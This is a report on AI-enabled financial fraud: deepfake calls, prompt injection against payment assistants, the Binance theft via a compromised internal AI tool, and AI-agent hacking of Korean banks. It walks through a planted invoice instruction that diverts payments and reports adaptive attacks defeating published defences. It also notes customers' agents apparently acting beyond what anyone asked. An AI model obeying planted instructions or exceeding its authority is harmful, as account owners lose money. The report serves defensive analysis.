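The simplest control is to call back on a number the company already has. ThePrint lists this among recommended practices, along with agreed "safe words". In another Hong Kong case in May 2024, an employee sent nearly HK$4 million after an almost 30-minute video call with a fake finance chief, and realised it was a scam when she checked afterwards, the South China Morning Post reported. Criminals discourage such checks by demanding secrecy and haste, so a company should make checks compulsory for everyone's requests, including the chairman's. Employees then don't have to decide whether to suspect a superior.

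Asking the caller a personal question can expose an impostor when there is no time to call back. Barr described a Ferrari executive who received a call from a convincing imitation of the company's chief executive, including the southern Italian accent. The executive exposed the fraud by asking something only the real chief executive would know. But criminals can also use AI to gather personal details, so a code word agreed in advance is safer.

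Hong Kong police have also recommended asking callers to make particular gestures, or switching to another language to see how they react, according to IFEC's *AI scams* (2025), a page for retail investors. Asking for a gesture would have exposed the Arup recording, but as real-time deepfakes improve, passing that test will be weaker evidence that a caller is genuine.

A bank can replace voice identification of customers with a *device-bound credential*, a secret key stored in the customer's phone. The bank sends the payment details to the phone, the customer unlocks it to approve them, and the phone produces a digital signature that the bank can verify. A cloned voice cannot produce this signature. But customers lose phones, and if the helpline registers a new one because the caller sounds like the customer, a criminal can use a cloned voice to register their own phone. The key also does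 not help when an authorised person is deceived into approving the payment, as happened at Arup and Fideuram.

In such cases the bank can still check where the money is going. Barr called the recipient a second point of control, after the sender's identity, and recommended extra reviews of large or unusual payments. According to Williams, a check of this kind worked at Fideuram, although the receiving bank made it and most of the money had already left.

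A delay can give the sending bank time to do the same, but it also holds up some urgent, honest payments. If Fideuram had held every payment to a new payee for 48 hours, none of the money would have left before 25 February, but Banco BPI would also have had no reason for suspicion until then. The delay would have protected Fideuram only if someone had used those two days to phone the real chief executive of Intesa.

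## AI assistants with access to accounts, and the Binance theft

The two officials at Fideuram arranged the payments because they trusted the people who seemed to have written to them. An AI assistant that reads documents and makes payments can also fail by obeying an instruction in a document that its user only wanted it to read.

### An invoice that contains an instruction

Suppose the owner of a small company tells an assistant to pay a supplier's invoice for €1,200. The assistant reads the payment details from the file and sends an order to the bank. But a criminal has added an instruction to the invoice, in type too small for the owner to notice, to send another €4,800 to a different account to settle old debts. If the assistant treats that instruction as part of its task, it makes both payments, and the bank receives two valid orders from a program the owner has authorised. This attack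 is called prompt injection.

A language model receives both instructions and data as text, so developers mark where the owner's request ends and the invoice begins, and train the model to give the owner's words priority. However, the model learns that priority from examples, so it holds for most wordings and fails for some. Databases avoid this problem because a programmer can send a command with a separate slot for the customer's input, and the database won't execute anything in the slot. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models enforce no such boundary, and warned that developers may never fully solve the problem.

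Developers can't train the model to ignore every instruction in a document, because the owner wants the assistant to follow some of them, such as "Pay within 30 days to the account below" on a genuine invoice. The model has to distinguish instructions the owner would approve from others, and a criminal can word a false instruction to resemble a real one.

The table compares the possible damage for three versions of the invoice assistant with different permissions.

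| What the assistant may do | Worst result of the planted line | What the owner still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Draft payments | A false draft | Check and approve every payment |
| Pay existing suppliers up to €500 a day | €500 a day to the wrong supplier | Approve new payees and larger amounts |
| Pay anyone, up to the balance | The criminal empties the account | Nothing |

The South Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, recommends separating permission to view from permission to change, and permission to write a message from permission to send it. An assistant that summarises documents doesn't need to send files to arbitrary addresses, so the company should block this in the system itself. Telling the model to ignore outside instructions isn't enough, because that rule is only more text that the model processes alongside those instructions. The column also recommends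 keeping a record of what the assistant read and did, and having a way to cut off its access immediately.

### Tests on a simulated bank account

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that measures how often such attacks work. One of its four settings is a simulated bank account. The assistant has 11 tools for reading files, looking up past transactions, sending and scheduling payments, and changing the customer's details or password. It is given 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill from a file or adjusting a rent payment after a letter from the landlord.

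The benchmark combines each task with nine attack goals, which gives 144 test cases. Some goals are to send money to the attacker's account or change the customer's password. Others are to reveal something private about the customer in the description of a small payment. The benchmark puts the malicious text where the assistant will find it during its task, for example in the bill.

A program then inspects the simulated account, so nobody has to judge whether the assistant's answer sounds safe. An attack counts as successful only if the assistant achieves the attacker's whole goal. The program also counts how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes, with and without an attack, because an assistant that refused to do anything would otherwise get a perfect score.

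In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of the ordinary tasks across all four settings without attacks, and about half of the attacks on it succeeded. Those attacks used fixed wording, but a criminal can keep rewriting the text until it works. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute described new attacks on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one.

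Published defences have the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their attacks to each defence. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero. A bank buying a filter should therefore ask whether the testers knew how the filter worked and tried to defeat it.

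Newer models resist attacks better in some settings than in others. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reported that no attack succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. The model did worse when it operated a computer through the screen, as an agent using a bank's website would. With extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the rate for 200 attempts to 57.1%.

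If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The measured figure was lower, which suggests that attacks consistently fail in some scenarios and succeed more easily in others, so the average rate is a poor guide to how safe any one banking task is. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, and these rates may not apply to them.

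### Limits that hold whatever the assistant reads

A company can also restrict what the model can do, on the assumption that some attacks will deceive it. AgentDojo included a simple version, in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any documents and loses access to the rest. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to about 7% without reducing the number of ordinary tasks it completed. A detector that scanned documents for planted instructions was about as effective against attacks, but its many false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69% to about 41%.

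Removing tools doesn't help when the attacker needs the same tool as the user, as in 17% of AgentDojo's test cases. The invoice is another example, because the assistant could pay the criminal with the same tool it uses to pay the supplier.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that addresses part of this problem. One model receives only the owner's request and writes a short program to open the invoice, find the amount and account number, and make one payment. A second model reads the invoice and fills in those two values but has no tools. The extra €4,800 payment can't happen because the program was complete before either model read the planted line.

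The criminal could still replace the supplier's account number with their own, and the program would make one payment, as planned, to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and checks it against a rule before using it. The rule might require the owner's approval for any account number that comes from an invoice and doesn't belong to an existing supplier.

With these protections, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of assistant without them. It also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. In some of the tasks it could no longer complete, a document determines the assistant's next step, as in "do whatever the landlord's letter asks". An owner might find such requests convenient, but they let anyone who can alter the letter control the assistant.

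Meta proposed a simpler guideline in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). An agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. The invoice assistant needs all three, so under the guideline a person has to supervise it.

An owner who has to approve 40 payments a day will soon stop reading them. If 35 of them are small payments to existing suppliers, the company can let those through and ask only about the other five. The approval screen should come from the bank and show the payee and amount the bank will use. An owner who sees only the assistant's description is in the same position as Fideuram's head of finance, who relied on information from the people he was supposed to guard against.

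### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume, where customers buy, sell and store digital currencies such as bitcoin. The FBI blamed North Korea and linked the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking campaign to which American authorities had attributed earlier thefts (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The US Secret Service agreed (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea has denied responsibility (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

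The attackers prepared for about five months. In its initial incident report, Binance (2026) wrote that an engineer on its wallet team, Engineer A, searched online in June for a way to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned what Engineer A did at work and who the engineer's colleagues were.

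In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer, Engineer B, through a real recruitment site. Engineer B had video interviews with a supposed personnel officer and the supposed head of a fake company, then downloaded a coding test onto a work computer. The test contained malware that the computer's security software did not detect, according to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026).

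On 20 October, the attackers used Engineer B's computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, then used the tool to compromise the computers of Engineer A and a third engineer, Engineer C. On Engineer A's new computer, they found a token, a digital pass that let its holder install programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later, they logged in to Engineer C's computer and used the stolen credentials to run a malicious program against the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets.

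A digital signature makes a cryptocurrency payment valid. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the secret keys used to create these signatures. The attackers instead got the signing service to approve their transactions outside the normal withdrawal process.

The first large transfers took four minutes, and an internal alert followed. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the theft continued because the attackers had also used the signing service to give their own program permission to move money from one of the wallets. That permission remained valid on the public ledger. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first, and Binance cancelled the permission 14 minutes later. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, 45% of the total. Binance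 promised to cover the loss itself.

### The AI tool's part in the theft

Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. Public reports show when the attackers used the tool, whose computer they used to reach it, and which two computers they compromised with it. The reports don't explain what the tool was for or how the attackers used it against the two engineers. Binance is keeping some technical details confidential so that other attackers can't use them.

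The attackers may have used prompt injection, planting text where the tool would read it to make it act on the other engineers' computers. They already controlled Engineer B's computer, so they may instead have used the tool as Engineer B could, if it had wide access to colleagues' machines. Or they may have exploited an ordinary flaw in the tool's software. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which is consistent with all three explanations.

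The tool also played a smaller part than some reports suggest. Constantin describes how the hackers used it to reach two developers' computers, then used stolen credentials against the signing service nine days later, though the article opens by saying that they used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. In threat-model terms, the tool helped with lateral movement, which the attackers might have managed some other way. Nobody has published evidence about how much time it saved them.

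Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. The other steps were a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to install programs, none of which, he said, required an AI model. Segal argued that security experts had spent years asking what hackers could do with AI but had paid much less attention to what hackers could do with a company's own AI.

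Segal is right that thieves used all of those methods before generative AI, but AI may still make them easier. A group that runs fake interviews at many companies could use AI to write recruiters' messages or prepare coding tests, though it is unclear from the published account whether this group did. The attackers also benefited from demand for AI, because they got their first opening when Engineer A downloaded the poisoned installer to get a coding assistant.

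Segal's practical advice has little to do with AI. He recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. He also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after a job interview has a reason to stay quiet, since reporting the malware means admitting to looking for another job. Companies should therefore promise in advance not to punish employees who come forward. Segal said he had no information that such silence played a part at Binance.

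### Which lessons apply to banks

Binance can't reverse a cryptocurrency transfer once the network has confirmed it, and a thief needs only an address to receive one. A bank transfer needs an account at another bank, which can notice something odd and hold the money, as Banco BPI eventually did in the Fideuram case. But this advantage seems limited, since Fideuram recovered, or the authorities froze, about 59% of the stolen money, not far above Binance's 45%. Instant bank transfers also leave the receiving bank little time to react.

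Customers withdrew funds, much as a bank's depositors might. IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026) reported net withdrawals of $4.72 billion. A bank would have trouble paying out that much quickly, because it lends out most of its deposits. But deposit insurance gives small savers less reason to panic, and a solvent bank can usually borrow from its central bank.

The lessons about access apply more directly to banks, which also have a service that gives payments final approval and engineers who can install software near it. The Binance attackers bypassed the usual withdrawal checks by going straight to the signing service. A bank whose fraud model and two-person rule apply only in the customer app would have the same gap. It should repeat the most important checks at the last step before the money leaves, and require a second person to approve any new software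 there.

Developers' computers are an obvious weak point, and Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that they are among the hardest devices to secure without hindering their users. Developers have to download and run unfamiliar code for their work. A bank can accept that some of these computers will be compromised and make sure that no single one can reach the payment system, either directly or through an AI tool connected to many other computers.

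By the final hours, Binance had closed the normal route for withdrawals, but a permission the attackers had created earlier still worked. A bank that shuts down a compromised agent could make the same mistake by leaving in place payments the agent had scheduled, payees it had added or access it had passed to another program. The bank's emergency plan has to include cancelling these as well.

### Customers' own agents at American banks

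A bank has less control over a customer's AI agent than over its own. A week before the Binance theft, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that major American banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given the agent their username and password, which most banks forbid. Some agents had also phoned call centres or appeared to do things nobody had asked them to do.

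The evidence is thin because Mills relied mostly on unnamed sources and gave no figures for the number of accounts or the money lost. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although sources said it had begun to block outside agents. Both can be true, since a bank may block agents as a precaution. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting them.

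One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell one agent from another, or to know whether a customer had authorised an agent. A correct password proves only that whoever logged in knows it. Suppose a customer gives an agent their login and asks it to pay the electricity bill. The next day, the bank receives an order for $3,000 to a new payee. The login looks the same whether the customer asked for that payment, the agent misunderstood a request, the agent followed an instruction planted in a web page, or a criminal stole the password from the company that runs the agent.

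Fraud models also have fewer reliable signals when customers use AI agents. Many of these models rely on how a customer types, which device they use and when they usually log in. A legitimate agent changes all of these at once, so the bank must either block many customers' agents or ignore signals that used to reveal thieves.

According to Mills, most banks let outside programs view accounts but not make payments, or are moving towards this. They already give budgeting apps this kind of access. Binance went further in August 2026, before the theft, by launching Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a customer's account. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-generated summary, notes that the service has no built-in limit on losses and leaves customers to set their own. Public reports of the theft do not connect it with Agent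 OS.

### Who bears the loss

American law protects consumers well against ordinary theft from their accounts. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers, someone who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft generally loses no more than $50. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it. The rule's official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who takes more than the customer agreed to. The customer bears that loss unless the customer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission.

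It isn't clear whether the same reasoning applies to agents. If it does, a customer who shared a password would bear the loss when the agent sends $3,000 to the wrong person. But Regulation E refers to a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court might decide that the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, or that the agent is only a tool and the customer made the payment.

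Prompt injection makes the question harder. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised when a thief obtained the customer's password through fraud. A criminal who plants an instruction in a web page causes the payment without the customer's consent, but never obtains the password. The customer would argue that this amounts to theft, and the bank would answer that the customer broke its rules by giving the agent access. The customer might also try to recover the money from the agent's supplier, whose terms of service may exclude such claims.

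Banks could avoid some of these disputes by giving each agent its own credential, which the customer approves in the bank's app and can cancel at any time. The bank would then have a record of which orders came from the agent, and could limit it to, say, $200 a day and existing payees. A criminal who deceived the agent could still misuse that allowance, but the customer could lose at most $200 a day rather than the whole balance.

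## The attacks on South Korean banks in autumn 2026

Hackers took customer data from at least 16 South Korean financial firms in the weeks before the Binance theft, which had taken about five months to prepare. Officials suspect that AI agents did part of the work in the South Korean attacks. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, called these attacks the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. In July, The Korea Times (2026) had reported that Korean finance had seen no major incident of autonomous AI hacking.

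### Sixteen firms and about 100,000 records

The first breaches came to light on 30 September 2026. By 5 October, seven firms had reported leaks, according to *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026). They were three of the country's largest commercial banks (Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana), Busan Bank, the savings banks Yegaram and Welcome, and the lender Hyundai Capital. Early estimates put the number of people affected at about 68,000.

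By 14 October, South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), had counted 16 firms hit and about 100,000 records exposed, as Park reported in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). The nine newly counted firms included two more savings banks, a federation of credit cooperatives, two online investment firms and two cryptocurrency businesses. The Korea Herald's *FSS chief vows stronger cybersecurity after data breaches* (2026) gave the same totals five days later.

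The rise from 68,000 to 100,000 may overstate how many more people the later breaches affected, because the first figure is a number of people and the second is a number of records. Someone who banks with two of the firms could be counted twice in the second figure.

The damage also varied widely between firms. Shinhan reported about 25,000 affected customers and Yegaram about 40,000, which together make up nearly all of the first estimate. KB Kookmin reported 119 and Hana 89. Even the full total is small by Korean standards. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) compares it with a 2025 breach at the online retailer Coupang that affected 33 million people.

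The stolen data included names, contact details and resident registration numbers (Korea's national identity numbers). For Shinhan's customers, it also included annual income and loan limits. Regulators found no evidence that the hackers had obtained account or card numbers, and the FSC's chairman saw no sign that they had data they could use directly to make payments.

Criminals can still use the data to deceive people. A caller who knows what a customer earns and how much the customer may borrow can pose convincingly as the bank's loan department. Hwang Sung-ho, who manages the security company Nord Security in Korea, told Park that a phone number has limited value until a criminal can link it to such details.

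### Entry through loan brokers' and employees' systems

At one bank, the hackers broke into a service that brokers use to check the progress of loan applications, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). At another, they got into a system that supports employees working on mobile devices. They didn't need to reach the banks' main systems.

A bank can close its ledger off from the internet, but loan brokers work for other companies and have to look up their clients' applications from outside. The service they use has to display loan details, so a hacker who gets into it may find valuable data immediately. Separating office computers from payment servers wouldn't prevent that theft, because the hacker doesn't need to move between them.

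The hackers may also have used *credential stuffing*, which Park lists among the likely techniques. It means trying usernames and passwords stolen from one service on many others, and it works because people reuse passwords. It requires no software flaw, so patching doesn't stop it, but asking for a second proof of identity usually does.

Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Lee that the indirect route explains why the damage was limited. Banks protect their supporting networks less well than their core networks, and the supporting networks hold only some of the information. Hwang also warned that the attacks might have been a first test, with larger ones to follow.

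Two other large banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, detected signs of attempted hacking but confirmed no leaks. Their defences may have worked, or the hackers may have moved on to easier targets.

### The evidence that an AI agent took part

Korean investigators found traces of a program called ARTEX on a server they believe the hackers used. ARTEX is an open-source, Chinese-language agent for *penetration testing*, in which a company hires or assigns someone to look for weaknesses in its systems by trying to break in. Unlike an ordinary scanner, which works through a fixed list of checks, an agent uses a language model to interpret each result, decide what to try next, and move on to another target when it gets nowhere. Anyone can download ARTEX, so criminals can run the same tests without permission.

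The most detailed evidence comes from CrowdStrike. On 7 October, its *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) identified computers linked to a campaign that had taken data from Korean financial institutions. Coker reports that CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a single internet address. The machine at that address was running ARTEX and held a file of Chinese-language instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Another server, in Hong Kong, held ARTEX settings and records of Claude Code sessions. The attacker had left folders on both machines open to outsiders.

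ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In separate Claude Code sessions, the attacker used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and the American model Grok 4.6. Claude Code can run on other companies' models, so the attacker's use of it doesn't prove that Anthropic's own model helped with the break-ins. But Coker reports that the attacker asked Claude to help find groups on the messaging service Telegram where people sell Korean data.

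These files are better evidence than the speed of the attacks, which officials and experts have also cited. Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University, told Lee that human hackers would need weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale, and considered AI involvement highly likely. However, criminals were using ordinary programs to scan thousands of systems and test stolen passwords long before language models existed. An AI agent would be expected to make a campaign fast, but attackers can also move quickly without one.

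| Question | What investigators found | What remains a suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Did an attacker use an AI agent? | ARTEX, its settings and session records on servers linked to the attacks | That agents were involved at all 16 firms |
| What did the agent do? | CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker used it to find flaws and break into certain services | That it worked with little human direction |
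| Who was responsible? | Instructions in Chinese, and one session containing personal details | That one person or group carried out all the attacks, or did so from China |

CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The headline of the Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) is based on a session in which the user asked for help with a CV. But *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the user had first entered a birth date that would make them 19. CrowdStrike cannot confirm that the person described was the attacker, according to *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026).

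The presence of ARTEX doesn't identify the attackers either. Later in October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described another group using it, also with a DeepSeek model, against targets around the world.

The police had identified 28 internet addresses by 8 October, most of which hid where the attacks came from. Financial authorities counted 33, in at least 12 countries. The police enlarged their team from 28 investigators to 43, adding specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation, according to *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists* (Jhoo, 2026). Past cases suggest that the police may never find the culprit. Korean financial firms have reported 18 suspected overseas attacks since 2024, and the authorities have identified the attackers in only two, according to *Attackers unidentified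 in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (The Korea Times, 2026).

### Automated searching and neglected basics

The regulators also inspected the rest of the industry, and by 8 October they had found security deficiencies in 130 of the 555 firms reviewed (23%). Common deficiencies were missing patches, unsupported software, no round-the-clock monitoring, and weak checks on who could log in to external systems and what they could do there. The last of these best matches how the hackers got in. Pape (2026), in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, likewise attributed the breaches to apparent failures of ordinary "cyber hygiene".

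On 9 September, three weeks before the first breaches became public, the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which inspects financial firms, summoned their security chiefs. It warned them that missing patches, accounts left active after employees had gone, and poor encryption had caused several recent incidents, according to Financial News' *Prepare for AI Hacking Threats* (2026). The firms had until November to correct such problems themselves.

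Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security in 2025, so low spending doesn't fully explain the failures. A bank can spend heavily on protecting its core systems and still overlook a small website for brokers.

AI and neglect can multiply each other's effects. An attacker who tests *n* systems and can break into a share *p* of them can expect *n* × *p* break-ins. If 3% of systems are weak enough to break into, a person who tests 20 a month by hand can expect 0.6 break-ins, while an agent that tests 500 can expect 15, even if it is no better than the person at attacking any single system. If the firms repair two-thirds of the weak systems, *p* falls to 1% and the agent can expect only five.

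The calculation leaves out any flaws that the agent can find and the person can't, which would also raise *p*. Public evidence about the Korean attacks doesn't show how many such flaws there were. The 23% can't be used as an estimate of *p* either, because a lack of night-time monitoring is a deficiency that doesn't necessarily give an attacker a way in. Comparing the deficiencies at the 16 breached firms with those at similar firms that weren't breached would be a better test of how much basic security mattered.

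### The network separation rule

South Korea introduced its network separation rule in 2013, after a cyberattack disrupted computers at banks and broadcasters. It requires financial firms to keep their internal networks physically separate from those connected to the internet. An employee might therefore use one computer for email and another for customer accounts, which limits how far an intruder can get.

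The rule also makes it difficult for firms to defend themselves with AI. Most of the strongest models run on their developers' computers, so a bank that wants one to search its internal software for flaws has to send the code over the internet. The same applies to security software that suppliers run in the cloud.

The Financial Services Commission began to make exceptions to its network separation rules before the attacks, because of concern about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Its *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026) set out the terms in May. Firms with at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 staff could apply for a one-year exemption, but only to test for weaknesses and use security tools. About ten firms would go first. They had to adopt other safeguards in place of separation and report their findings to the government.

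The first tests were encouraging. The Korean journalist 도 (2026) reports in *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대* that advanced models analysed millions of lines of code within hours, and did so consistently whatever the skill of the bank's own security staff. The models' usefulness to a bank also depends on how many of the flaws they report are real and how many real ones they miss.

In September, the Financial Services Commission (FSC) lowered the eligibility thresholds to 2 trillion won and 300 staff and allowed electronic payment firms to qualify (*Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies*, 2026). That made 75 firms eligible for 15 places. The FSC was due to choose firms provisionally on 7 October, a week after the first breaches became public.

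The attacks made the FSC more determined to go further. According to The Investor, its chairman argued that closing networks and restricting access "can no longer keep pace with evolving AI attacks". On 5 November, the FSC announced that a task force would draft a plan by the first quarter of 2027 for replacing the rule in stages with an AI-based security framework. *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026) also reports experts' warnings that easing the rule before safeguards are ready could create new vulnerabilities.

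These warnings are reasonable, because each new connection to an outside model is a possible route into the bank. The supplier may hold the bank's source code and a list of its unfixed flaws, which would be very useful to anyone who broke into the supplier. If the model can also change internal systems, a hacker who takes control of it could do what the Binance attackers did with that company's AI tool. A bank can reduce these risks by giving the model a copy of the code on an isolated machine with no customer data, and having employees make any changes.

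The Korean breaches don't clearly show that network separation has failed. The hackers got in through systems that had to accept outside connections, so the separation rule could not close them off completely. There is no public evidence that the hackers reached any core network. Separation may have helped keep them out of those networks, or they may never have tried to enter them. Either way, a bank could open a channel for AI security tools and still keep its ledger separate.

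On 1 December, the FSC confirmed that it would lift the rule only for firms with advanced security (도, 2026, *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질*). This condition is prudent, but it may exclude many electronic finance providers and online investment firms, among which inspectors found deficiencies relatively widespread. The firms with the most flaws could therefore be the last to get the best tools for finding them. The FSC's May plan partly addressed this by offering smaller firms help with AI security checks and their cost.

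The December plan also covers the customers' agents that have caused problems for American banks. The FSC intends to set common standards for an agent's identity and the authority its owner has given it, and to clarify who is liable when a transaction goes wrong.

### Holding chief executives and boards responsible

The FSC also plans to make chief executives and boards more accountable for security, but has not settled the details. A year before the attacks, the legislator Kang Junhyun complained that security incidents kept happening and nobody was held accountable, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kang Junhyun Points Out "Repeated Security Incidents in Financial Sector"* (2025). Kang called for simulated hacking, compulsory on-site inspections and punitive sanctions. After the October breaches, a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the five largest commercial banks.

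The case for holding chief executives responsible is that security chiefs often lack the power to fix the problem. A security chief may know that the brokers' website is unsafe, but the lending department earns money from it and may refuse to close it for a week. The chief executive can overrule that department and raise the security budget.

How well a penalty works depends largely on what it punishes. If executives lose their bonuses whenever customer data leaks, they have a reason to report fewer leaks, and a careful bank that was unlucky is punished as much as a negligent one. A penalty for leaving a critical patch uninstalled for months would encourage banks to install patches sooner, provided that inspectors check. Regulators were also to blame. The FSC's chairman told parliament that "even in some very basic areas, our response has been inadequate".

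The regulators are also trying to avoid making firms too cautious about patching. The FSC's May plan promised reduced penalties, or none, for minor system errors caused by rapid patching, as long as the firm restores service quickly and protects its customers. Without that promise, an executive who faces punishment for every outage might delay a patch and risk an attack.

### Whether AI lowers the skill an attacker needs

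South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said after the attacks that AI now lets people hack "with ease even without specialized skills". Hwang Suk-jin made a more limited claim to Park, that AI automates parts of an attack that used to require expertise. Banks face new attackers if novices can now do what once took an expert, but if AI mainly saves time for people who could already hack, banks face more frequent attacks from the same people.

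The attacker CrowdStrike described looks more like a moderately skilled person attacking many firms than an expert or a complete beginner. The attacker left session records where anyone could read them, which a careful professional wouldn't do, and seems not to have known where to sell the data, which an experienced data thief probably would. But the attacker managed to set up ARTEX and connect it to an outside model, and may have worked as a security researcher if the CV was genuine.

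Earlier hacking tools also let people use techniques they didn't understand, but beginners were usually stuck when a tool produced an unexpected result. A language model can explain the result or try something else. AI helps less with the later stages of the crime, when the thief has to find a trustworthy buyer, collect the money and avoid arrest.

The CyberCartel campaign targeted more than 400 institutions in Latin America, but that figure can't be compared directly with the Korean total of 16, which counts only firms that lost data. The Korean total excludes Woori and NongHyup, where the hackers tried and apparently failed to break in.

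India's cybersecurity agency warned in November 2026 about unauthorised payments. These would be more serious than the Korean leaks, in which the hackers took data but no money. However, a warning can't show how often such payments happen or how many depend on AI.

In Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it had banned, the share belonging to medium- or high-risk actors rose from 33% to 56%. This could have happened because AI made less skilled people more dangerous, or because skilled criminals took up AI in greater numbers.

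The increase could come from the way Anthropic finds and bans accounts. This would be *selection bias*, in which the cases available for study differ systematically from the whole group of interest. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 200 higher-risk offenders use a model in each of two periods. In the first, the company catches 20% of the low-risk offenders and half of the higher-risk ones, so it bans 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, and the higher-risk share is 33%. In the second, it focuses less on minor misuse and catches only 8% of the low-risk offenders. It then bans 80 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, and the higher-risk share rises to 56% although the offenders haven't changed.

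The bias can also make Anthropic's figures understate the rise in dangerous users, because the most capable criminals may be best at avoiding detection or may use models that Anthropic doesn't control. The attacker in Korea ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek's model, and a study of banned Claude accounts would miss that activity. The true rise could therefore be smaller or larger than the figures suggest.

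## Claude Mythos Preview and tests of AI attack capability

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Very few people could use it. Bank supervisors had worried about the model for six months before the attack in South Korea, but the attacker there worked mainly with much weaker models that were open to anyone.

### Why the announcement alarmed supervisors

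Anthropic's researchers wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*. Banks use the same operating systems and browsers, often alongside decades-old software. They also share cloud companies, so a single flaw at one of these companies could expose much of the industry.

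Within days, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned Wall Street's bank chiefs to an urgent meeting. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned that the model could "crack the whole cyber risk world open", and said regulators had to work out quickly how well it could really find and use flaws. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase said AI had made cyber risk "worse", but Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley told analysts that "AI is our friend".

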